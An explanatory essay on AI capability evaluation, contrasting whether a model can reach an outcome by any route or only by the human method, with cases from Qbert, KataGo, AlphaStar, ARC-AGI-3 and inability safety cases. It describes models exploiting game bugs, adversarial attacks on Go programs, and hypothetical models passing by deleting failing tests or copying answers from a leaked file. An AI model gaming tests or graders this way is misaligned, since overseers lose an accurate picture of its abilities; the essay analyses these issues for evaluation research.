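# Whether a capability evaluation should ask if a model can find any solution or if it can do the task as humans do

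## The two questions and the terms needed to discuss them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Developers, governments and outside researchers use such tests to find out whether a model can, for example, write working software or break into a computer network. A driving test is similar in that it shows whether a candidate can stop at a red light, but reveals little about whether he usually will. Evan Hubinger makes the same distinction in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), a forum post on AI safety. In his terms, a capability evaluation would test whether a model could copy itself onto other computers if it were trying to, while an alignment evaluation would test whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

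Saying that a model is "able" to do a task can mean that it can find any solution or that it can do the task as humans do. A commenter on Hubinger's post raised this distinction. The post compared two ways of training a model on a task before testing it. In imitation learning, the model learns to copy examples of the task done well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the training strengthens whatever behavior scores highly. Hubinger ranked imitation as the more trustworthy of the two for testing capabilities, but the commenter pointed out an exception. An expert's method may require many skills that are hard to learn, so a model trained on expert examples could fail where a model trained by reinforcement learning finds a different solution, as one learning algorithm did when it discovered a bug in the Atari game Qbert.

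Hubinger agreed, and replied that the two procedures in some sense evaluate different capabilities, since one tests whether a model can find a way to do the task and the other tests whether it can do what humans do on the task. Which one matters more may depend on why someone cares about the evaluation. He thought that in many cases the human way might be more useful to test, since an evaluator might care a lot whether a model can replicate complex human labour and not at all whether it can find "some weird hack".

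The *outcome question* is whether the model can complete the task in any way at all, and the *method question* is whether it can complete the task by the means a human expert uses. A yes to the method question implies a yes to the outcome question, but the reverse does not hold. If an evaluator trains a model on a hundred expert games and it still plays badly, that is some evidence that the model can't play as experts do. It is little evidence about what score the model could reach, because there may be an easier route that no expert game contains. If the evaluator instead rewards the model for points and it learns to score them, that answers the outcome question but leaves the method question as open as before.

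*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a January 2025 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, raises the commenter's worry again. It lists several "boring" reasons why training on human examples might understate what a model can do, including that the model might do better with "inhuman strategies" than by imitating people.

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools or training that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. A *subskill* is a component ability that the human method requires, as parallel parking requires judging distances in a mirror. An *unintended solution* is a way of meeting the scoring rule that the evaluator did not foresee or did not mean to allow. For example, a pupil might answer a geometry question meant to test trigonometry by drawing the triangle to scale and measuring the side with a ruler. An *exploit* is an unintended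 solution that relies on a bug or loophole in the task, its environment or its grader, such as clipping a pedometer to a dog during a step-counting contest. Calling a solution "unintended" does not by itself settle whether it deserves credit, since the pupil found a real, if crude, way of measuring triangles, while the dog's owner did not walk the steps that were counted.

### What it takes to have a capability

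Both questions depend on what "can" means, which philosophers have debated for about a century. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies that literature to language models. In short, it proposes that a model has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". The paper reaches this definition by refining simpler ones, using the example of whether an imaginary man, Kevin, can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

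Before anyone can test Kevin, somebody has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. Harding and Sharadin call these two choices together an operationalisation construct, and they call the standard for a right answer the success condition. The test has to require reliable success, because Kevin could get a single vase right by guessing. The machine equivalent is a made-up model named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It could produce any text, including any right answer, but nobody would credit it with knowing anything.

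Failure can also be misleading. Kevin will do badly with vases in a dark room, but he still has his eye for them. Language models are just as sensitive to conditions, and their scores can change with the wording of a prompt, worked examples placed before the question, and the procedure for sampling each word. This suggests counting a model as able to do a task if it succeeds reliably under some set of conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners use roughly this definition.

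They also think it is too generous. Kevin might have seen these vases with their labels before and remember the labels. Or he might be picking out the battered vases, which on this shelf happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, a language model told to output 57 whatever comes next will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Their real example is BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three simple rules could largely explain the score. One rule was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers built examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT did worse. A rule that gives right answers on the test items but fails when their incidental features change is called a *shortcut*.

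So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. In plain words, their definition runs:

*M is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this holds reliably across the test items: if the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at X, then M succeeds at X.*

This doesn't require a model to have intentions. The proposed test uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and it has two parts. The output should change when something in the input that matters to X changes, and it should stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If a model is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 changes its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" does not. The model that outputs 57 on instruction fails the first part. An evaluator then discards every output that fails either part and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest. If very few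 outputs remain, they provide little evidence.

How a model succeeds matters only through the choice of X and its success condition, and the evaluator makes both choices before applying the definition. Harding and Sharadin would score the addition of two-digit numbers by whether the output equals the sum. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A model that had memorised all 8,100 sums would pass both halves of the test, since its answers would change with the numbers and not with the phrasing. On this account the model can add two-digit numbers, even though it never carries a digit. Harding and Sharadin likewise accept in a footnote that it seems fair to say Kevin can detect forgeries if he has memorised every Ming vase, or uses a rule of thumb that is right about all of them. Memory and rules of thumb are disqualified in the earlier examples because they do not cover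 every case.

But Harding and Sharadin also allow success conditions on what happens inside a model, such as a requirement that it represent certain properties of the input or perform a certain sort of computation. Their definition therefore lets an evaluator set X to either "get the sum" or "get the sum by adding columns and carrying". This gives Hubinger's remark more support than it had in the comment thread. The outcome question and the method question define X differently, and there is no further fact about which X is the model's *real* capability.

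The definition of X can change how an evaluator treats a run that exploits a bug in a game. If X is "reach this score", a bug that yields the score every time is an excellent way of doing X, and a model that can dependably trigger it has the capability. If X is "play the game well", the best explanation of the same run is that it was directed at the bug, so an evaluator who follows the procedure discards it as a non-attempt, which counts neither for nor against the model's ability to play.

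One acknowledged limit of the outside test is that it cannot distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. Column addition and a complete table of sums are nearly such a pair when the numbers have only two digits. An evaluator who cares about the difference has to use longer numbers or find a way to look inside the model.

Training raises a separate difficulty for the case the commenter described. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so on their view further training strictly produces a different model. If a little training brings out a performance, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the capability. By the same reasoning, if a long search by reinforcement learning ends in a bug, that is much weaker evidence about the original model than about the trained one.

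None of this establishes whether X was the right thing to test, which is a matter of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kevin's success with Yuan vases is evidence about his skill with Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Harding and Sharadin point out that the same test can be valid in one evaluation but not in another, because the model will face different work in each. Their argument differs from Hubinger's, but they also conclude that the right test depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

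### Three standards inside "the way humans do it"

Doing a task the way humans do it can mean at least three things: that the model uses a method humans use, that the rules permit its method, or that its method keeps working when the task varies. Someone who complains that a model "didn't really do the task" may mean any of these.

A simple multiplication problem can show the difference between the two questions. Four pupils take a school test that bans calculators, and all four write 782 as the answer to 23 × 34.

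One pupil multiplies 23 by 34 using long multiplication, as the class learned it. She works out that 23 × 4 is 92 and 23 × 30 is 690, then adds them to get 782. Another pupil halves and doubles. She writes 23 and 34 side by side, then repeatedly halves the left number, dropping any remainder, and doubles the right. This gives 11 and 68, 5 and 136, 2 and 272, and 1 and 544. She crosses out the row whose left number is even and adds the remaining numbers on the right, 34 + 68 + 136 + 544, to get 782. This method works for any two positive whole numbers. A third pupil uses a calculator under the desk, and a fourth has a leaked answer sheet.

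| Pupil's method | Is it the method the class uses? | Does this paper permit it? | Does it work on new numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long multiplication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halving and doubling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Calculator | No | No | Yes |
| Leaked answer sheet | No | No | No |

No two rows match. All four pupils pass under the simplest form of the outcome question, and only the one who did long multiplication passes under the method question. Most of what an evaluator might want to argue about concerns standards between these two.

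Using the class's method doesn't guarantee the other two virtues, though the table may suggest otherwise. Most of the class will also have memorized the times tables up to 12 × 12. Reciting them is a human method, and the paper permits it, but it gives no answer for 23 × 34. People also take shortcuts, and a model that copied people faithfully would copy those too.

An evaluator also has to make each standard more specific before applying it. For the human method, the evaluator has to say which humans. Many people have multiplied by halving and doubling, which is known as Russian peasant multiplication, and accountants use calculators at work. For the permitted method, the evaluator has to say which rules apply, since next week's exam may allow calculators and using one would then pass. For the method that survives variation, the evaluator has to say how much variation, because the answer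 sheet works perfectly in a school that never changes its exam. Harding and Sharadin make the same allowance for Kevin, who could make a living at an auction house that handled only vases he had seen before. They advise varying a test only in ways that the model could meet in use.

Hubinger's "weird hack" can be sorted the same way. An evaluator who objects to a hack because it breaks the rules needs a clearer rule, and one who objects because it will stop working in the next version of the task needs to vary the task. Neither remedy requires the model to work as a person does, and halving and doubling would still pass under both.

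The case for requiring the human method is strongest when the evaluator wants to learn about subskills. A pupil who does long multiplication by hand shows that she can multiply single digits, carry, and keep her columns straight, all of which she will need for long division. If another pupil gets the same answer with a calculator, her teacher can't tell whether she has those skills.

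## Games: high scores reached without playing as people do

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) described the Qbert bug that came up in the exchange with Hubinger. They came across it while testing whether a simple optimisation method from the 1970s could match newer ones at eight Atari games. In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, avoiding enemies and changing each platform's colour to complete the level.

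### How a search for points found a bug

The player in their experiment was a neural network with about 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The network received the four most recent screen images and gave a value to each possible joystick move, and the program made whichever move had the highest value. Training started from random parameters and repeated four steps for the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors:

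1. Make 798 copies of the current network, adding a little random noise to the parameters of each copy.
2. Have every copy play one game, and record its score.
3. Rank the copies by score and discard all but the best 50.
4. Average those 50 into a new network, giving the best copy about 8% of the weight and the fiftieth about 0.02%.

This kind of procedure is called an *evolution strategy*. Nobody shows the copies how a person plays, and only the score affects which copies survive. A copy that earns its points through a fault in the game is therefore as likely to survive as one that earns the same score by playing well.

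Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each game continue after the player lost a life, so that training could find strategies spanning several lives. In one odd strategy it found, the network collects some points at the start and then stops progressing through the level. When an enemy is right next to it, it jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies too. The player loses a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life, so the network keeps repeating the cycle.

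Whether this is an exploit is debatable. The game's designers presumably didn't plan for it, but the game doesn't malfunction, and a patient human could do the same thing.

The other solution is a clear exploit. The network completes the first level and then jumps from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For a reason Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not identify, the game does not move on to the second level. The platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to almost 1 million points before the game's time limit runs out.

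The network has to clear a level before any of this happens, so a game with a huge score shows that the network has enough ordinary skill to play one level of Qbert. The game never reached the second level, so the score is not evidence of how well the network would play it.

### Can it score a million?

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks on Qbert in this way, then had each play 30 games. The best network averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The other two averaged about 16,673 and 5,137.

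A standard deviation larger than the mean suggests that the games fell into two very different groups, and they did. The network that had found the bug scored low in 22 of its 30 games. *Back to Basics* does not list the individual scores, but the published figures are enough to estimate them. Suppose the eight good games all ended on one score and the 22 bad games all ended on another. To produce that mean and that standard deviation, the good score has to be about 980,000 and the bad score about 2,000. (A slightly different formula for the standard deviation gives 970,000 and 6,500.)

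So the answer to "can it score a million?" depends on how an evaluator summarises the 30 games:

- **The best game** gives roughly a yes. The score came close to a million, and the time limit was probably all that kept it from going higher.
- **The mean** gives about a quarter of a million, which is probably not close to the score of any game the network played.
- **The median** gives a few thousand points, because the fifteenth and sixteenth games in order of score both belong to the low group. By this measure the bug-finding network is worse than the one that scored about 16,673, which did so in game after game with a standard deviation of only 6 points.

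The success rate is more informative than any of these. The network reached the very high score in 8 of 30 games (27%).

Only one of the three networks that the training method produced in this comparison had a mean anywhere near that size. Someone who trained a single network and got one of the other two would have concluded that the method reaches a few thousand points, or perhaps 17,000. Three training runs are too few to say how often a network trained this way would find the bug.

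Producing the bug in 27% of games does not by itself show that the network *can* do it. But Harding and Sharadin require reliability only under some set of background conditions, and an evaluator may be able to find one. The network always makes its highest-valued move, and its 30 games differed in how they began, with up to 30 random idle moves. If the game is otherwise deterministic, replaying one of the eight openings that led to the bug would produce it every time. The network would then have the capability, although it would need the right opening to show it.

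Networks trained in this way were often unreliable, whether they exploited a bug or used a legitimate strategy. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out a wall of bricks. The best Breakout network made a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it to collect many points quickly, a good strategy that other learning methods also find. Yet that network averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158, and from some openings it quickly lost with only a few points.

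### Beating a Go champion without being good at Go

In a game against an opponent, a program can score highly because of a fault in the opponent, as well as a fault in the game like the one in Qbert. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 steps of search per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

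Their method, *victim-play*, trained a new program, the *adversary*, against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Losing every game to a strong opponent would have slowed learning, so the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later versions, and then versions with more search.

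The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left stray stones in the area KataGo controlled, and KataGo passed as though it had won. Under the strict computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for an area with enemy stones in it, so it lost. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

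The researchers repeated the training against the defended KataGo and got a different adversary, which does not depend on how the game is scored. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo only a little. The adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, and still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

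Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. The second would rank above every professional in the world if it were rated only on its games against KataGo, but below most amateurs if it were rated on its games against people. Ordinary rating systems assume that a player who beats a stronger player is stronger still. That assumption fails here, so beating KataGo doesn't show that the adversary can play Go.

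Humans can also use the ring attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack himself without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. A machine found a method that no person is known to have used before, and people then learned it, so an evaluator who defines the human method as whatever experts do today may soon have to change that definition.

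In response, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 test games against a new version of KataGo using a small amount of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further, it won 47% of its games against that version when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search.

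Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of defence more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own continued training on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of alternately training a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender. For the third, they rebuilt the program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness. The table gives results from both teams.

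| KataGo or its replacement | Search steps per move | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | none | Original ring attack | 100% |
| Undefended, 2022 | 4,096 | Original ring attack | 97.3% |
| Undefended, 2022 | 10 million | Original ring attack | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained ring attack | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | New "gift" attack | 91% |
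| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 56% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | 65,536 | Final attacker of the race | 42% |
| After nine rounds of arms race | 512 | Newly trained ring attack | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | Retrained ring attack | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then finds that a rule against repeating positions forbids it to recapture.

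The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race defender won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 steps of search. Both kinds of extra training stopped the attack that the defender had practised against, but newly trained attackers still beat the defender, often with a small fraction of the compute used to train it. Most of the new attacks were rings again, with a different size or a different arrangement of stones inside. Tseng and colleagues note that people find all these variants easy to handle.

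So KataGo also fails the test of whether it does the task as humans do. It beats every professional, yet it lacks a concept that amateurs learn easily, and years of play by enthusiasts and professionals had apparently not revealed this. An evaluator who watched KataGo win thousands of ordinary games could reasonably have assumed that it judged groups of stones much as a strong human does, only better.

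### Giving the machine a person's hands and eyes

An evaluator can also require play closer to a human's by restricting what the machine sees and how fast it acts. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of the designers of the StarCraft program of that name, explains why such restrictions matter even in chess. Chess becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search if there is no time limit, and a contest in writing fast code if the limit is one microsecond. The rules on the board stay the same, but players need different abilities to win. Choi argues that changing how players interact with a game distorts it and may remove whatever made it interesting to test.

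StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which each player builds an economy and an army and can command hundreds of units. In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar, built by the AI company DeepMind, won all ten of its games against two professionals. It did not have to move a camera around the map as people do, and it had looser limits on its speed than the later version.

Many viewers thought AlphaStar's speed and accuracy had decided the matches. Commenters on *Did AlphaStar just click faster?* complained that it had controlled fighting across about three screens at once, which no human can physically do. They also objected to comparing players by actions per minute, the usual measure of speed, because people make many redundant clicks while nearly all of AlphaStar's could be useful. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* agreed that speed and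 accuracy mostly explained the wins, but added that a fair comparison would also have to consider mouse accuracy, camera control and the difference between combat and other actions.

DeepMind (2019) announced a new version with stricter limits, which it set with Dario Wünsch, one of the two professionals. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the limits in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Each limit makes the competition more equal in one respect but leaves it unequal in another.

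AlphaStar gets full detail only for the part of the map its camera shows, and it has to use actions to move the camera, so it has to divide its attention as a person does. But it can select units anywhere on the map, more flexibly than a person can. It also receives its view as a list of facts instead of a picture, and the list includes things that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades and units hidden behind other units.

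AlphaStar is capped at 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. By the game's own count, it averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on which of the three races it played, against 234 to 317 for human players. The cap doesn't remove the program's advantage in the quality of its actions, because a person's fastest minutes contain many repeated clicks, whereas a program can make a different, exact action at every step. Because the cap covers five seconds at a time, AlphaStar could also in principle use most of its 22 actions in one second.

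About 110 milliseconds pass between an event on the screen and AlphaStar's response. AlphaStar also decides in advance when to observe the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it can be late to respond to something unexpected in between. These delays prevent instant reactions, but AlphaStar never misclicks or gets tired.

Under these limits, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players. Wünsch, also an author of the work, said that AlphaStar felt fair and that its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman.

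The limits only partly explain this. AlphaStar first learned by imitating players in 971,000 recorded human games, and later training penalised it for straying too far from what it had learned. Vinyals and colleagues think this training is why it does not seem to use the abilities the interface still allows. A program trained on wins alone, with the same camera and cap, might have found uses for all of them.

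One could also see the limits as a mistake. A former semi-professional player, commenting on a forum copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argued that skill at StarCraft is simply the ability to work out the right actions very fast. On this view, slowing a machine down because it thinks quickly is like making a sprinter carry weights. The argument is persuasive about speed of decision but less so about speed of hand. People differ in both, but human muscles limit hand speed in a way that has little to do with strategy, and Vinyals and colleagues say that the game's designers had such physical limits in mind.

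AlphaStar's developers varied the cap on its actions in a simplified version of the training. Lowering the cap a great deal made AlphaStar weaker, as one would expect, but so did raising it. They suggest that a faster program may spend its training perfecting small fights and learn fewer strategies. If they are right, the limit changed what the program learned as well as making the test fairer.

Vinyals and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses. It played its rated games under anonymous accounts, so its opponents could not study it. KataGo's history suggests that such probing could matter a lot.

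### One model, two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules by experiment. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

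In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep and loses the rest of its reasoning after each turn. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. With it, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in a run that cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7%.

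Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

The two scores are easy to mix up, and The Next Web admits having done so. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a very large gain over the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A widely repeated comparison instead set Sol's 7.8% against Astra's 99.9%, which did not come from that harness. Sol would also have done better with more memory. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported that preserving Sol's reasoning and condensing its conversations roughly tripled its scores.

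The Standard harness makes conditions equal between different companies' models, as ARC Prize intended, but not between models and people. People remember their reasoning from turn to turn without writing it down, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions they play under. However, ARC Prize mentions that its human testers had no scratch pad, so they lacked even the notes available in the Standard harness. In a further setup, the model could also run its own code, and it wrote maze solvers and simulations of the games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

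ARC Prize compares machines with people by counting the actions a player takes. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median count among those who completed it. This baseline is somewhat more demanding than the typical person's performance because it excludes people who gave up. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected machines to keep using more actions than people, even in games the machines could finish.

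Because the games are turn-based, fast reactions give no advantage, and a low action count rules out finishing a level by trying everything. Such a count is much better evidence of understanding than a Qbert score. ARC Prize also read the notes in which the model tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans, using its own compressed algebraic shorthand. But an action count doesn't measure the thinking between actions. A player who mentally tries out thousands of continuations can finish a level in the same 40 moves as one who simply sees what to do.

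## Choosing the question from the purpose of the evaluation

Whether the Qbert network did well depends on how someone will use its score, and the same is true of tests with more at stake. A regulator may test a model to see whether it is safe to release, while a company may test the same model to see which tasks it could automate. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, point out that both groups call this a capability evaluation. Of the more than 125 papers they sampled, about 57% belonged to the benchmarking tradition, which compares systems on a standard set of tasks, and only about 10% to the tradition that tests for safety. Anyone who uses a published score to judge danger may well be relying on a test designed to rank systems.

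### What each purpose requires

An evaluator who wants to put a limit on the harm a model could do should ask the outcome question. If a program empties someone's bank account, the loss is the same whether it guessed the password or found a route no human thief had thought of. The best attempt also matters more here than the typical one. Suppose a model broke into a network in 8 of 30 attempts, the rate at which the Qbert network reached its huge score. If the attempts were independent, the chance of failing ten times out of ten would be (22/30)^10, or about 4.5%, so an attacker who made ten attempts would have a better than 95% chance of getting in.

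Models should be compared under the same conditions, so that a difference in scores reflects the models and not the tests. But equal conditions are not enough if the test has an unintended solution. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks by working them out. Model B works out 45 and copies the answers to another 25 from a file that the evaluator left in the test environment by mistake. B wins by 70 to 60 if every success counts, but A wins by 60 to 45 if only worked solutions count. A company whose own work comes without an answer file should pick A. Someone worried about models reading files they shouldn't will be more interested in the 25 tasks that B copied, though these don't show that A is unable to copy, because A may have noticed the file and left it alone.

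A forecaster usually needs to ask whether a model does the task as humans do. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), Burden argues that prediction is at the core of all evaluation, since calling a system fit for its purpose means predicting that it will perform acceptably on future tasks. Knowing which subskills a model uses makes such predictions possible. If a model fixes a bug by reading the error message and tracing the fault, it will probably be able to fix other bugs the same way. If it passes by deleting the failed test, its score doesn't show how well it would fix other bugs, and may fall sharply once someone protects the tests. A trend in such scores partly reflects flaws in the tests.

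Forecasts of danger are an exception. Developers look for *precursor capabilities*, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) object that nobody can yet rigorously show that the precursor has to come first. Both abilities might appear at once, or a model might acquire the dangerous one without the precursor. A forecaster who watches only for the skills that a human would need first could get no warning, so forecasts need outcome tests as well.

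An evaluator who wants to claim that a model has a cognitive ability, such as planning, has to ask how the model gets its answers. The model doesn't have to plan the way people do, since a model that plans by an algorithm no person uses is still planning. But the evaluator has to rule out success without any planning, for instance because the model remembers the solution. Under the rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a study gets the top mark for construct validity only if it defines the ability precisely, distinguishes it from similar abilities, and addresses alternative explanations such as memorisation and pattern matching.

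### What a success or a failure shows

An evaluator who has chosen a question can get either of two results, so there are four inferences to keep apart.

| Result | What an evaluator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Success, any method allowed | The model can complete this task under these conditions. | Whether it has the skills a human would use, and whether it would still succeed without the route it took |
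| Failure, any method allowed | This much effort by the evaluator did not bring out a method that works. | Whether more effort, better tools or a different setting would bring one out |
| Success by the human method | The model can complete the task and has the subskills that the task requires. | Whether it can combine those subskills in longer or different work |
| Failure by the human method | Under these conditions, the model could not carry out at least one part of the human method. | Whether it can complete the task in some other way |

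A failed test never proves that no method would work. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a success sets a firm lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. On the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, which are programming faults that let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory. Project Naptime then gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several, which is 20 times the first result.

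The lower bound applies only to the test task. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart expect it to do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set. The gap between test and real tasks can be large, as in biology, where writing a protocol is clearly different from carrying one out. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts with an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another trial, 153 people did laboratory work, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multistage procedure. However, a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and it tested models from mid-2025.

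### The argument from inability

Developers often want to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous. They can't let it attack a real power grid to see whether it succeeds, so they use a *proxy task*, a test task that stands in for the real one. Redwood Research divides the process into four steps. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through a cyberattack example that shows what each step involves:

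1. Specify a risk metric, which is a measure of the harm in question. In the example, it is how much the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
2. Construct a proxy task. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system.
3. Elicit the model's best performance on the proxy task.
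4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to the risk metric. If a non-expert using the model still does worse on the challenges than a cybersecurity apprentice would, the developer concludes that the model won't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level in a real attack.

Redwood Research treats the result as an upper bound, a level of risk that the model will not exceed in a particular deployment. The reasoning is short:

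- If the model could do the dangerous task, it could do the proxy task.
- The model cannot do the proxy task.
- Therefore, the model cannot do the dangerous task.

The argument is valid, so any fault must be in a premise. GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% shows how the second premise can be false. Barnett and Thiergart also question the first, which requires that success at the proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous task. It isn't necessary if the model can take another path that the evaluators did not anticipate.

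Swimming a length of a pool is a good proxy for swimming the English Channel, but not for getting to France, because someone who can't swim could take a ferry. A proxy for a dangerous task can easily have the same flaw if the evaluator designs it by listing the steps a human attacker would take. The evaluator means to ask the outcome question but asks the method question instead, so a model that fails the proxy may still be able to do the dangerous task another way.

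A proxy can also be harder than the real attack, in which case a model may fail every challenge and still manage the attack. Redwood Research's definition accounts for this by allowing a proxy to consist of easier components of the dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing the easiest routes to harm first, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is sensible, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones showed that a model can fail at something people find easy and still succeed at something they find hard.

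A proxy can provide evidence even if a model could do the dangerous task without passing it. Suppose that 30 of 100 models could do the task, 27 by the route that the proxy tests and 3 by some other route, and that only those 27 pass. Of the 73 models that fail, 3 are dangerous, so failing lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 4%, but doesn't prove that it can't do the task. If the 30 were split evenly between the two routes, 15 of the 85 models that failed would be dangerous, or about 18%. These numbers are invented, and in practice evaluators can't know the real split because there may be routes they haven't thought of.

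Goemans and colleagues accept this limit. They argue that a model lacks the capability only for conventional cyberattacks, which experts understand well enough to list. For novel attacks, they propose that the developer monitor for new threats after release, revise the safety argument when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. They admit that harm may come faster than monitoring can detect it. A developer also can't effectively recall a model once people have downloaded copies.

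The likelihood of an unforeseen route depends on who is looking for one. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes an easily omitted premise that the team looking for dangerous strategies is sufficiently competitive with both the users and the AI systems at finding them. Redwood Research thinks this is fairly simple to assess when the danger comes from people. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and is probably more skilled. Barnett and Thiergart agree that proxy tasks could be justified for misuse, though only with a lot of expertise. They see no clear way to justify them for an AI system acting on its own, because the system might do harm in inhuman ways that don't require competence at those tasks.

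These two cases are more similar than they seem, because a criminal can also ask a model to find the route. The evaluators have the same model and could find the same routes, but only if they let it search beyond the steps on their own list.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests that researchers measure how similar various tasks are, then check that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks they can safely test before applying it to the dangerous one. They could require an R² above 0.25, for example, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in scores on the other tasks. This would rule out irrelevant proxies, but it can't show that doing well on the proxy is necessary for doing the dangerous task. Running ability probably predicts swimming ability, for instance, but someone who runs poorly because of a bad knee may still be an excellent swimmer.

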